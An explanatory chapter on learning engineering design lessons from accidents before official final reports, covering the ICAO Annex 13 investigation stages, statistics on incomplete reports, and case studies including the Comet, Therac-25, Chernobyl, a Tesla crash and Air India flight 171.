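# Learning design lessons from accidents before the official report is final

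## How accident investigations release what they learn

After a serious accident in a regulated industry, a public body usually investigates and then writes a final report on what happened and why, which can take years. Meanwhile, other machines of the same design stay in use, and the engineers responsible for them have to decide whether to change anything. Learning before the final report means drawing design lessons from incomplete evidence, acting on them where waiting looks more dangerous than being wrong, and correcting them as better evidence arrives.

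This section starts with civil aviation because nearly every state uses the same written procedure for investigating accidents and releasing the results in stages. AI developers, by contrast, have no permanent public investigator. The aviation procedure is Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states. The thirteenth edition, *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (ICAO, 2024), took effect in November 2024, and *Update from ICAO Accident Investigation Section* (Thormodsson, 2026) still lists it as current.

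Annex 13 contains Standards, which use the word "shall", and Recommended Practices, which use "should". A state that cannot comply with a Standard must notify ICAO, while states undertake only to try to follow a Recommended Practice. The sole purpose of an investigation under Annex 13 is prevention. Courts and disciplinary bodies may look into blame separately.

### From the first notification to the final report

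The state on whose territory an aircraft crashes normally runs the investigation, though it may delegate the job to another state or to a regional body. It first sends a *notification*, as quickly as it can, to the states responsible for the aircraft's registration, design and final assembly, and to the state where the operator has its main office. ICAO also gets one if the aircraft weighed more than 2,250 kg or was a turbojet. The notification lists the aircraft, the time and place, the dead and seriously injured, and what is known so far about the sequence of events, but it does not explain the accident. The investigating state must not wait for missing details before sending it.

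Each of those states may then appoint an accredited representative to the investigation, and the representative may bring advisers from the airline or the manufacturer. Some of the engineers best placed to change the design can therefore see wreckage and recorder data long before the public does, but they need the investigating state's consent to disclose what they learn.

The *preliminary report* comes within thirty days and gives the facts investigators have gathered so far, without a conclusion on cause. If the accident involves matters that directly affect safety, the state must send the report as soon as it has the information.

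The 2024 edition of ICAO's Annex 13 has a Standard requiring the investigating state to send this report to the other states concerned and, for aircraft above 2,250 kg, to ICAO. Publication is only a Recommended Practice, and only for accidents that "draw heightened public attention". ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirm that the investigating state may mark the report confidential. An engineer who is not a recipient may therefore have nothing to read on day thirty, even though the state has met every binding obligation. Publications from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, differ on this point. *Timely Accident Reports Strengthen Aviation Safety*, by its safety director (Searle, 2025), says that states must publish the report within thirty days. IATA (2023) had described the duty as submitting the report to ICAO, and its step-by-step guide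 to the procedure, *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), correctly says that states "should" publish it.

A *safety recommendation* is an investigator's formal proposal for preventive action. The investigating authority must recommend any action it considers necessary to take promptly, at any stage of the investigation. ICAO requires only that a recommendation be based on information from an investigation, so investigators can issue one before they know the cause. The state that receives it does not have to adopt it, but must reply within ninety days with what it has done or is considering, or explain why it will do nothing.

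If the final report is not out within twelve months, the state must publish an *interim statement* on each anniversary of the accident, describing the investigation's progress and any safety issues raised so far. The statement need not contain analysis, and Annex 13 itself sets no minimum level of detail. If the state publishes neither document within a reasonable time, another participating state may ask it for permission to release a statement of the safety issues. If that second state gets no reply within thirty days, it should release the statement after coordinating with the other participants.

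The *final report* is the investigating body's completed account. Before releasing it, the investigating state sends a draft to the other states involved, which have thirty days to comment, or sixty if they ask for more time. The investigating state must then work each state's comments into the text or, if that state prefers, append them. The finished report has four parts: factual information, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations. It omits the names of the people involved, and investigators may include passages from witness statements or cockpit transcripts only where the analysis needs them. The investigating state must publish the report as soon as possible and, "if possible, within twelve months". If new and significant evidence emerges after that, the state must reopen the investigation.

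Under these rules, the facts tend to come out before the reasoning. Annex 13 puts the investigators' analysis and opinions, including those about recorder data, among the records that a state must normally withhold from anyone outside the investigation. The draft final report has the same protection. A reader of the preliminary report therefore gets the raw observations and has to interpret them without the investigators' analysis.

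### Six terms and one invented accident

Drawing lessons before the final report requires some care with words. ICAO defines "causes" and "safety recommendation" but not "finding" or "hypothesis", so some of the definitions below are ICAO's and the rest are working definitions. The example accident is invented.

A regional jet lands at night in heavy rain and runs off the end of the runway. The flight data recorder shows that brake pressure stayed at zero for six seconds after touchdown. At 60 metres a second, the jet covers about 350 metres of runway in that time. The brake pressure reading is a *fact*, an observation that remains true whichever explanation turns out to be right. The investigators include it in their preliminary report without saying why the pressure stayed at zero.

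A protective feature in this jet's brake system holds the brakes off until the wheels are spinning, so that the aircraft never lands on locked wheels. The recorder reading has at least two possible explanations. The wheels may have skated over standing water without spinning up, in which case the feature worked as designed. Or the wheels may have been spinning and a faulty sensor failed to register it. Each is a *hypothesis*, an explanation that the evidence allows but has not established. The reading fits both equally well, so it can't be used to choose between them.

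In the second month, the investigators write to the aviation authority that certified the jet. They propose that it warn crews to expect late braking on wet runways and to allow for the extra distance. The authority and crews can act on this safety recommendation without knowing which hypothesis is true.

At about the same time, engineers at a different manufacturer, whose aircraft has a similar feature, read the preliminary report. They write in their design file that no single signal should be able to hold the brakes off for more than two seconds. They also note the evidence they relied on and the test results that would make them reconsider. This entry is a *provisional lesson*, a design lesson drawn before the final report and labelled as open to revision. The label distinguishes it from an ordinary design rule because later readers can see what the rule is based on.

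The final report appears after twenty months. Bench tests have shown that both wheel-speed sensors worked. "The wheel-speed sensors were serviceable" is now a *finding*, a statement the investigating body has adopted after analysis and review. A finding need not describe something that went wrong, and this one rules out a hypothesis.

ICAO defines a *cause* as the actions, omissions, events or conditions, alone or in combination, that led to the accident, and a *contributing factor* as something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. Neither term assigns fault. In this report, the cause is the standing water combined with a protective feature that had no time limit, and a blocked drain beside the runway is a contributing factor.

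The second manufacturer's lesson has held up, although its engineers could not have known in month two that it would. If they had written instead that the sensors were unreliable and needed replacing, they would have treated a hypothesis as a finding and wasted effort on parts that worked.

### How often the final report fails to come

Twenty months is a fairly optimistic assumption. IATA counts final reports and has published its count several times, but the figures are easy to misread when compared.

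AirlineRatings' *IATA Urges Timely, Thorough & Public Accident Reports* reported the count from 2023, in which 96 of 214 investigations met the requirements. IATA (2024) gave a figure for 2018 to 2023. For the same years, a paper that IATA and two other industry bodies submitted to the 2025 ICAO Assembly found final reports for 57% of 269 accidents. The widely repeated figure of 43% without a final report comes from that paper. IATA (2026), published in March, has the newest figure.

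| Date of count | Years of the accidents | Number of accidents | With final report | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2018–2022 | 214 | 45% | 55% |
| June 2024 | 2018–2023 | not given here | 49% | 51% |
| September 2025 | 2018–2023 | 269 | 57% | 43% |
| March 2026 | 2019–2023 | 203 | 63% | 37% |

Part of the improvement comes from late reports arriving. The drop from 43% to 37% is also partly due to a change in the period covered, since the newest count leaves out 2018 and includes 66 fewer accidents. These numbers alone are not enough to conclude that states have become much better at finishing investigations. IATA does report a gradual rise in completed investigations and more frequent interim statements, but it calls the overall pace inadequate.

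In the 2023 count, only 31 of the 214 investigations, or about one in seven, had produced a report in under a year. That slightly overstates the problem, because some of the 2022 accidents were not yet a year old, but engineers will usually wait more than twelve months for a final report.

The share of accident reports that are completed varies widely by region. IATA puts it at 81% in the Commonwealth of Independent States, 78% in North America, 75% in Europe, 60% in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 19% in Africa. The regional numbers are small enough that a single report can move a rate by several points, but that doesn't explain Africa's 19%. Some of the missing reports concern fatal accidents. Searle counted twelve of these, which killed 242 people in total. FlightGlobal named one in September 2025, the 2022 crash of a China Eastern Boeing 737-800 that killed 132 people.

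*Silence as Risk* (Stovold, Wilson and Bond, 2026), an analysis for aviation insurers, names criminal proceedings as the most common source of delay in accident reports. Some states suspend the safety investigation, or restrict its access to evidence, until the courts have finished. Accidents in conflict zones or with suspected hostile acts make up a disproportionate share of those that never get a full public report. The paper also cites limited resources and states that investigate their own airlines or air traffic services. These obstacles have little to do with how hard the accident is to explain, so an outside engineer can infer very little about the evidence from a long silence.

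In response, ICAO's Council adopted an amendment on 27 March 2026 that ICAO says is meant to keep conflicts of interest from halting or compromising investigations. The new guidance encourages a state with such a conflict to delegate the investigation, or to invite ICAO or other states to observe it. The amendment also clarifies that investigators must have unrestricted access to all evidence without delay. It will apply from 23 November 2028. Searle (2026), in *The Safety Paradox*, argues that the revision leaves no room for political sensitivity as an excuse. Stovold and colleagues are more guarded and note that it introduces no sanctions. Their reading seems safer, because publishing a final report is already a Standard, yet more than a third of the accidents in IATA's latest count still lack one.

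### The investigators' word and the duty to warn

In his 2025 article, Searle was firm about whom to believe in the meantime: "The report of the investigators is the only word that matters." He was writing a few weeks after the preliminary report on the crash of Air India flight 171, amid much speculation in the press and on social media. He argued that an official report, even an inconclusive one, tells families and professionals what investigators know, what they are still examining and what they have ruled out, and that commentators without access to the evidence cannot reliably do any of this.

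The same rules, however, require investigators to recommend urgent measures at any stage and to send safety-critical information at once. IFATCA's *Joint Position Paper*, which IATA co-signed, repeats this duty. The duty to warn conflicts less with Searle's position than it first appears to. His sentence is about whose account of the accident deserves belief, while the duty is about when to warn and falls on the same investigators he wants people to trust. He does not argue that airlines or manufacturers should leave a known hazard alone until the final report.

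Learning early is harder when investigators have released little or nothing. But a manufacturer that waited for the final report before making any design decision would, on IATA's latest count, still be waiting after more than one accident in three. Annex 13 does not require manufacturers to wait. Accredited representatives may report to their own states during the investigation so that those states can take safety action, and the prescribed format for the final report includes a place to list safety actions that others have already taken.

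## What happens when a cause is settled too early

Companies that change a design before the final report have to work from hypotheses. They risk a *premature conclusion*, treating a hypothesis as established before the evidence supports it. The opposite error, waiting too long for proof, kept the Boeing 737 MAX in service between its two crashes.

Knowing how an accident ended makes faint warnings look obvious. It is fairer to judge decisions by the information people had at the time. Some of the decisions below were fairly sound by that standard, even though people died.

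### The Comet: back in service on a list of guesses

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers for the British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) on 2 May 1952. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the day, and the pressure difference across its cabin wall was about 50% greater than usual. On 10 January 1954, a Comet registered G-ALYP left Rome for London and broke up at about 27,000 feet near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people aboard.

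BOAC suspended its Comet passenger services straight away. The next day it met de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which advised the government on whether aircraft were fit to fly. The meeting led to a joint committee to decide what to modify. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) lists the causes the committee thought possible: vibration of the control surfaces, structural failure in a gust, a fault in the flying controls, metal fatigue, explosive decompression of the cabin, and an engine fire. The committee thought fire was the most likely cause.

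Metal fatigue is the growth of cracks under repeated loads, even when the metal could easily bear any one of them. A pressure cabin takes one such load on every flight. But when the committee considered fatigue, it thought mainly of the wing, because cracks had recently appeared in a prototype's wing during testing. It also considered decompression, but it worried about the window panels and saw no reason to suspect the cabin's main structure.

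Engineers then modified the fleet to guard against everything on the list. They even put steel plate around the engine turbines in case a blade broke off, although nobody had a record of that happening. On 5 March Sir Frederick Bowhill, who chaired the government's Air Safety Board, told the minister that nobody had yet found a cause that satisfactorily explained the disaster. He added that the loss of another Comet near Calcutta in 1953, which an Indian court had blamed on a violent storm, might conceivably have had the same cause. He still saw no justification for special restrictions, since "everything humanly possible" had been done. Lord Brabazon, the chairman of the Air Registration Board, wrote that the modifications would cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested".

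Passenger flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April a second Comet, G-ALYY, crashed near Naples, killing everyone aboard. Like the first aircraft, it had left Rome, and it had been flying for about as long and had reached about the same height.

The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a short history by the American aviation regulator, attributes the resumption of flights to a belief that the modifications had fixed the unknown cause. Letters from the time support a slightly different reading. The advisers openly said they did not know what had happened at Elba. But they prematurely assumed, without testing, that their list of possible causes was complete, and so an aircraft protected against every item on it must be safe.

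The committee had reasonable grounds for trusting the cabin. In July 1953, when British engineers were starting to worry about fatigue in pressure cabins, de Havilland had repeatedly pressurised the front section of a Comet cabin. Its skin cracked at the corner of a window after about 18,000 cycles. No Comet had made more than about 800 pressurised flights when that test began, and G-ALYP had made 1,290 when it crashed, so the test appeared to show a margin of nearly fourteen to one.

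But De Havilland had already used the section for strength tests, at up to twice the normal working pressure. An overload of that size permanently stretches the metal where the stress is highest, such as at the corners of windows. When the pressure returns to normal, those places carry less stress than before and take longer to crack, so the section probably resisted cracking better than the cabins in service. De Havilland had also closed the section's open end with a stiff bulkhead rather near the windows in question, which may have changed the stresses around them.

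R. H. T. Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, knew that the earlier overloads might have lengthened the section's life, but he judged that 18,000 cycles was more than enough to allow for the effect. The court found this reasonable given what was known at the time and did not blame the company. That seems fair. A careful reader in March 1954 who had seen the full test history could have asked for a test on a cabin without previous overloads, but would have had little reason to suspect the cabin more than the wing or the engines.

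The more general weakness was visible at the time in the advice to the minister, in which two senior advisers wrote that the cause was unknown but still recommended resuming normal service. Brabazon's phrase about imagination shows that the passengers' safety depended on how much a committee had managed to think of in a few weeks. When the case for resuming operation rests on the number of fixes, and none of them has been shown to prevent the accident that happened, a reader should treat the cause as still open.

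More evidence was also coming. The Royal Navy had first located something on the seabed with underwater television on 12 February. G-ALYP's engines reached their manufacturer only on 21 March, two days before flights resumed, and the front of the cabin reached the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, the government's aviation research centre, on 15 April. The engines turned out to have had no failure that could have caused the accident, and the fire had started after the aircraft broke up. Italian pathologists found injuries from explosive decompression and burns that appeared to have occurred after death, though it is unclear whether the committee had those results in February. But officials had expected to recover far less wreckage than the roughly 70% of the aircraft's weight that was eventually recovered.

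After the Naples accident, the minister withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness, and Sir Arnold Hall, Farnborough's director, took over the technical investigation. A second aircraft had apparently failed in the same way despite the earlier modifications, so Hall's team could give less weight to many of the causes suspected before. On 18 April he decided to test a complete cabin. His engineers submerged the fuselage of another Comet, G-ALYU, in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to simulate flights. The cabin burst at the corner of a window after the equivalent of 3,060 flights, including those the aircraft had actually made.

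The 3,060 flights in the tank were still well above the 1,290 flown by G-ALYP and the 900 flown by G-ALYY. Farnborough's head of structures estimated that they might correspond to about 2,500 in service, because the tank left out some sources of vibration. Nominally identical structures also vary in fatigue life by a factor of at least nine when the stress is high, so it was no surprise that the three failures differed by a factor of just over three. Strain gauges then indicated a stress of more than 40,000 pounds per square inch at the edge of the window. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, but as an average over two or three inches of skin. Finally, an Italian fishing boat brought up the piece of G-ALYP's cabin roof where the break had begun, and it showed signs of fatigue.

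W. Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, accepted that the cabin had burst but still thought it improbable that two aircraft would both fail from fatigue so early. He could not name another cause, and he agreed that eliminating every alternative would make fatigue the most probable one. The court relied on this argument, which works only if the list of possible causes is complete. A similar argument had failed in March, but the court also had a cabin that had failed in a test and a fractured panel from the wreck.

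The court was more careful about the Naples accident, where the sea was too deep for salvage. The minister told Parliament that fatigue had caused the Elba accident, but that the court could give no positive answer for the one at Naples (Hansard, 1955).

### The Therac-25: a fix that ended the search

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that nobody ever officially investigated the accidents. Leveson and Turner (1993) pieced together the standard account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, from lawsuits and regulators' files.

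The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. Its X-ray mode needed a beam current about a hundred times greater because a metal filter absorbed most of the output. A rotating turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. If the turntable was in the wrong place, the beam could reach the patient with nothing to spread or weaken it. An earlier model had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against this, but AECL relied on software for much of this protection in the Therac-25.

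At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, on 26 July 1985, the machine stopped five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators routinely did after the machine's frequent minor faults. It kept stopping, and after the fifth pause it would not let her continue. Leveson and Turner report that an AECL technician later estimated the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, when a typical single treatment is about 200. The patient died of her cancer that November. Had she lived, she would have needed a hip replacement because of the radiation damage.

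AECL could not reproduce the fault. Its engineers suspected that one of the three switches that reported the turntable's position had briefly failed. When they deliberately wired in that failure, they found weaknesses in the design, including that a fault on a single switch line could send the computer an ambiguous position. They changed the mechanism to tolerate such a fault and added a software check on the turntable's movement. These changes were a sensible interim measure because the hypothesis was plausible and the weaknesses were worth fixing whether or not they had caused the overdose.

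The trouble began when AECL told hospitals that an analysis of the hazard rate showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. But in its final incident report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), AECL admitted that it could only suspect the cause. Its quality assurance manager later testified that tests of the switch had been inconclusive.

Even a perfect repair of the switch would leave every other cause of overdose in place. The larger claim, that the machine's total risk fell by a factor of 100,000, could therefore be true only if those other causes together made up no more than one part in 100,000 of the original risk. AECL had no grounds for assuming this, especially about the software, since its 1983 safety analysis had left out software errors. *The Therac-25 Incidents* suggests that the figure may have come from combining the switch's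 failure probability with those of the other interlocks, as if they could only fail independently. AECL may have meant only the part that senses the turntable's position, where such a number is at least conceivable, but hospital staff understood the figure to cover the whole machine.

In September 1985 a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a different kind of protection, a device independent of the computer that would check the turntable's position. In November Canada's radiation regulator asked for such a device and for the machine to shut down fully after a dose-rate fault instead of letting the operator continue. A lawyer for the clinic repeated the request for the device in January 1986 and reported four more incidents with the turntable. AECL did not install the device, but it cut the number of permitted retries from five to three.

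As an interim measure after the Hamilton accident, AECL told users to visually confirm the turntable's position before each treatment. About three months later, with the modifications done, it let them return to normal practice. AECL thus withdrew a precaution that worked whatever the cause of a wrong position.

In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped red burn on her hip. The hospital's staff considered chemotherapy and the slotted trays used to shape the beam as possible causes, and even X-rayed the patient's heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes. They wrote to AECL, which replied with two pages of reasons why the machine could not have caused the burn and said that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown. Its physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed in an overdose because of the new safety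 devices, and cited the letter that claimed a safety improvement of five orders of magnitude.

In Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986, an operator setting up a patient's treatment typed "x" for X-ray, then quickly corrected it to "e" for electron. The machine delivered an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second and displayed "Malfunction 54". AECL's engineers spent a day on tests, could not reproduce the message and said an overdose was impossible. They suggested an electrical fault, but an outside firm looked for one and found none. The clinic put the machine back into use on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction while treating another patient, and both men died of their injuries.

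The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, reproduced the fault, which AECL had not managed to do. He and the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed, repeated the entry until the message came back. The fault depended on how quickly she edited the entry. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and if the operator corrected the mode and finished within that time, part of the software never registered the change.

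The sixth overdose, at Yakima in January 1987, came from a different software fault. The program checked the turntable only when a counter was not zero. The counter could only hold numbers up to 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the software skipped the check. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable out of place. AECL told users to inspect the turntable by eye again, and in February it announced an independent position sensor, seventeen months after the Hamilton consultant had recommended one.

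The FDA's Ed Miller noted that the same fault had probably caused the Hamilton overdose, and that the switch repair "did not really solve the problem". Leveson and Turner also think a software error probably caused the overdose, but they add that nobody can now identify it. So the switch hypothesis is doubtful but not disproved. AECL's decisions would have been premature even if the switch had caused the overdose, because the company could not have known that in 1985.

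The Yakima staff had a confident letter and no other reports of injuries, so their conclusion is easy to understand. AECL had much clearer warning signs. For the same event, it had a fault it could not reproduce, tests it called inconclusive and a claim of near-perfect improvement. In June 1985 a physicist in Georgia, where the first patient had been burned, had also asked AECL whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam, and its engineers told him it could not. AECL later said that nobody had reported that injury to it before a lawsuit arrived, so it may not have recognised the question as a warning. But the burn at Yakima came after the repair, and if AECL had regarded the switch explanation as a hypothesis, it would have treated the new injury as a test of it.

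### Chernobyl: blame that pointed away from the reactor

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a turbine could briefly keep the cooling pumps running as it slowed down. The reactor was at low power, and nearly all its control rods were out of the core. Seconds after the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and destroyed the reactor.

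Later that year, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, published its *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident*, known as INSAG-1. The report relied on what a Soviet delegation had presented in Vienna in August. It attributed the accident mainly to the operators' errors and rule violations, which certain features of the reactor had made worse. It discussed the reactor's positive void coefficient, which means that the nuclear reaction speeds up when cooling water turns to steam, but a reader would still have come away thinking that a disciplined crew could have run the reactor safely.

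In 1992 the same group revised its view in *The Chernobyl Accident: Updating of INSAG-1*, or INSAG-7, drawing on newer Soviet studies that were much more critical of the reactor's design. INSAG-7 gave more weight to the reactor's physics and control rods, and to the failure of Soviet institutions to act on known problems. It also withdrew some accusations against the operators, including INSAG-1's claim that the rules forbade sustained operation below 700 megawatts of thermal power. No such rule had existed. INSAG-7 still faulted the operators for letting the reactor drift into a dangerous condition and continuing the test.

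Each control rod had a length of graphite hanging below the section that absorbs neutrons. When the rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with about 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod moved down, the graphite displaced that water. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so an emergency shutdown could at first speed up the reaction at the bottom of the core. Soviet specialists had measured this effect at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. They seem to have thought the conditions in which it mattered would never arise, and the rods were not changed.

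INSAG's experts did not have that history in 1986, so they could hardly have written the later report then. A careful reader could still have noticed that the evidence came from a delegation led by Valery Legasov, a deputy director of the Kurchatov Institute, which had been responsible for the scientific side of the reactor's design. His position was a reason to want an independent source before accepting that the operators were chiefly at fault, though it did not make the Soviet account false.

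The remedies were the other warning sign. The Soviet delegation announced in Vienna that reactors of this type would keep every control rod at least 1.2 metres inside the core, which takes up almost exactly the column of water that caused the trouble. It also announced extra neutron absorbers in the core and, later, more highly enriched fuel, both of which reduce the void coefficient. These are odd priorities if the main problem was that the crew broke the rules. When the official explanation is operator error but the repairs are to the machine, the engineers who chose those repairs probably know or suspect something that the explanation leaves out.

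Because of those early changes, Chernobyl is a weaker example than the Comet or the Therac-25 of physical harm caused by settling on a cause too early. Soviet engineers made the remaining reactors safer despite the blame placed on the operators, and no second explosion followed. The early account mainly harmed the people blamed and engineers abroad. In 1987 a Soviet court sentenced the plant's director, chief engineer and deputy chief engineer to ten years each. For six years, engineers abroad who relied on INSAG-1 had an account centred on the operators' conduct. They could have spent that time asking whether their own shutdown systems might briefly make things worse, and whether the people who knew about such a defect had told the operators.

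## Weighing early evidence and press accounts

Hospital staff in Yakima believed a letter from the company that made their machine, and INSAG relied on a delegation led by a man from the institute behind the reactor's design. Most evidence from the first weeks after an accident has a similar weakness. Engineers who ignore all of it will learn nothing until the final report, so they need a way to judge how far to trust each claim. A car crash in Texas is a good first example because the investigation is over and readers can compare the early claims with its findings.

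### The Tesla that seemed to have no driver

On the evening of 17 April 2021, a Tesla Model S ran off a residential road in Spring, near Houston, hit a tree and caught fire, killing both men inside. Rescuers found one body in the front passenger seat and the other in the back. Mark Herman, the local constable, said his investigators were "100 percent certain" that nobody had been in the driver's seat, according to KHOU's *Two dead in wreck involving Tesla*. The positions of the bodies had convinced them. Within two days the Associated Press had sent the claim around the country. Fortune's copy of the AP story, *In fatal Tesla crash, ‘no one’ was driving, investigators say* (2021), added that it was unclear whether the car's driver-assistance system had been in use.

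The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, corrected the story in stages. In May, NTSB (2021) announced that home security cameras had filmed the owner getting into the driver's seat and the passenger getting in beside him. Investigators had also tested a similar car at the site and found that Autosteer, the part of Tesla's Autopilot that steers, was not available on that stretch of road. In an October update, NTSB (2021) reported that the damaged steering wheel and the car's event data recorder showed that people had been sitting in both front seats and that the car had reached 67 miles an hour.

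When the NTSB finished its investigation in February 2023, Fortune (2023) reported the NTSB's explanation that the driver's seat was empty because the driver had apparently moved to the back after the impact. *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire*, the NTSB's report, gives the probable cause as excessive speed and loss of control by a driver under the influence of alcohol and two sedating antihistamines. The first reports also had the wrong time for the crash, which KHOU put at about 11:25 p.m., more than two hours after the NTSB's time of 9:07 p.m.

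Herman's investigators saw two bodies, neither of them behind the wheel. They inferred from this where the men had been sitting at the moment of impact, which follows only if neither man moved afterwards. Herman does seem to have considered whether someone could have climbed between the rows, and he called it almost impossible. But the car was on fire, so a man who survived the impact would have had a strong reason to try.

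An engineer who believed Herman's mistaken account would have worked on detecting an empty driver's seat. The NTSB instead drew lessons about drunk and speeding drivers, and it favoured alcohol detection, better driver monitoring and systems that help keep a car to the speed limit.

ABC13 reported that Tesla said on a 26 April earnings call that someone had probably been in the driver's seat. Tesla had the most to lose from the story, but it was closer to the truth than Herman, who was wrong despite having no obvious stake in the answer. A source's interest is a good reason to look for independent evidence, but it doesn't make the source wrong.

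### Sorting the claims

An engineer following an accident can keep a list of claims, one to a line, and split any claim that combines an observation with an inference. For example, "Neither body was in the driver's seat" goes on one line and "nobody was driving" on another. For each line, the engineer asks who observed it and how, who gains if people believe it, what has been left out, and whether it shares an origin with another claim. Stories that repeat a single source belong on one line, however many outlets ran them. Each line also needs a date, because the list will need checking again whenever investigators publish something.

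Different kinds of sources tend to lead to different errors. Recorder data is generally the best evidence available, but a recorder only stores signals from sensors. It can show that a switch was electrically off, but not what moved the switch. Recorders can also burn or lose power, and investigators normally publish only extracts. In the Spring, Texas, crash, the fire destroyed the car's onboard data store, and the NTSB had to recover a damaged module from the seat-belt and airbag system. It helps to ask which sensor produced a reading, whether it still had power, and who chose the extract.

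Photographs of wreckage are hard to interpret because impact, fire and rescuers all move things. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) found both thrust levers near idle in the wreckage of Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787 that crashed in June 2025. A photograph of them would suggest that a pilot had pulled the power back. But according to AAIB's *Preliminary Report* (2025), the flight recorder showed the levers at take-off thrust until impact. Before drawing a lesson from the position of any object in the wreckage, it helps to ask whether the crash or its aftermath could have moved it there.

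An investigator has at least reviewed the facts in an official preliminary report. The main weakness of these reports is omission, because readers tend to assume that a problem the investigators did not mention did not exist. Listing what one would expect such a report to cover, then checking for gaps, can help readers notice what is missing.

Companies know their products best but often have the most to lose. AECL told the clinic in Tyler that an overdose was impossible, and a second patient received one soon afterwards. A company's warning about its own product deserves more weight than its reassurance, because the warning goes against its own interest. In both cases, the engineer should ask whether the company has released data that others can check.

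Police officers and firefighters reach the scene first and are usually reliable about what they saw there. But reporters press them for an explanation on the first night, before anyone has examined the recorders. Anyone using these early statements needs to separate what the responders saw from what they deduced.

Witnesses often misjudge the order and length of events, and may mix in what they have since read. They tend to remember their own routine actions better. The Therac-25 operator, for instance, remembered her typing well enough that the fault could be reproduced. It is therefore worth recording what witnesses did and perceived separately from what they think happened.

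A leak can reveal a fact that officials are withholding. But the leaker decides what to pass on, and readers cannot see the rest. Readers can ask how the source would know, whether a document exists, and why the information came out when it did.

Experts who comment on an accident mostly reason from facts that are already public. Ten experts relying on the same preliminary report have no more evidence than one would, so the first question is whether an expert has seen any evidence that isn't public.

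### What the AAIB published about Air India 171

The flight left Ahmedabad for London Gatwick on 12 June 2025 and crashed into a medical college hostel about half a minute after take-off. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people aboard and 19 on the ground. The AAIB published its preliminary report a month later. The report's central facts come from the forward flight recorder, which had its own backup power. The rear recorder was too badly damaged to read by the usual means.

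| Time (UTC) | Event in the preliminary report |
|---|---|
| 08:08:39 | The aircraft leaves the ground |
| about 08:08:42 | It reaches 180 knots. Immediately afterwards both fuel switches go from RUN to CUTOFF, one second apart |
| about 08:08:47 | An emergency turbine begins supplying hydraulic power |
| about 08:08:52 | The switch for engine 1 returns to RUN |
| 08:08:56 | The switch for engine 2 returns to RUN |
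| about 08:09:05 | A pilot transmits a Mayday call |
| 08:09:11 | The recording ends |

Each engine has a fuel switch between the two pilots, with a lock that someone must pull against before moving it. Both engines lost speed when the fuel stopped. They relit after the switches returned to RUN, and engine 1 had begun to recover before the crash.

The AAIB paraphrased the cockpit conversation in two sentences. One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other answered that he had not. The report does not identify the speakers or place the exchange in the timeline. It also does not explain why the switches moved. The AAIB wrote that they "transitioned", which could describe movement caused by a person, a mechanical fault or an electrical fault. In a reply that August, the Ministry of Civil Aviation (2025) confirmed that the report contained no conclusion.

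In a 2018 bulletin, the FAA warned airlines that the locks on some Boeing 737 fuel switches were disengaged. The 787's switches have a similar design. Air India told investigators that it had not done the suggested inspections because the bulletin was advisory. The airline had recorded no fault with the switches on this aircraft since 2023. The AAIB recommended no action to operators or manufacturers "at this stage", but that does not clear the aircraft, since investigators were only a month into their work.

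Respectable publications soon added to these facts. SKYbrary's *Preliminary Report, B788 (VT-ANB), vicinity Ahmedabad, India, 2025*, on an aviation safety reference site, claims that the voice recording "confirms" that one of the pilots caused the loss of fuel, although the AAIB had published only a question and a denial. Hindustan Times' *Why did AI 171's fuel switches move to cutoff?* took the same exchange as a sign that the cutoff might have been unintentional. The newspaper also listed fuel quality among the causes ruled out, but only the samples from the ground supply had passed, and the small amount of fuel recovered from the aircraft still needed testing. It also reported that the landing gear had retracted normally, although the AAIB had found the gear lever in the down position.

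The missing timings matter most in a dispute over the ram air turbine, a small emergency propeller that drops into the airstream when the main power supply fails. Hindustan Times' *Fuel switches and the competing theories in Air India Dreamliner crash probe*, an opinion column from May 2026, describes two camps. Many Indian pilots, along with some engineers and air force veterans, think an electrical failure came first, and they point to airport camera footage showing the turbine out almost as soon as the aircraft was airborne. The other camp believes a pilot acted deliberately.

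The footage can't show whether the electrical explanation is right, because the engines drive the main generators, and stopping both engines would also deploy the ram air turbine. Recorder data show the turbine supplying hydraulic power four or five seconds after the switches moved. The electrical explanation would be much better supported if the turbine deployed before the switches moved, but the AAIB has not published the time of deployment.

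Some people in both camps have something to protect. A finding of deliberate action would blame a man who has died and cannot respond, while a finding of an electrical fault would be costly for Boeing, Air India and the airline's owner, the Tata Group.

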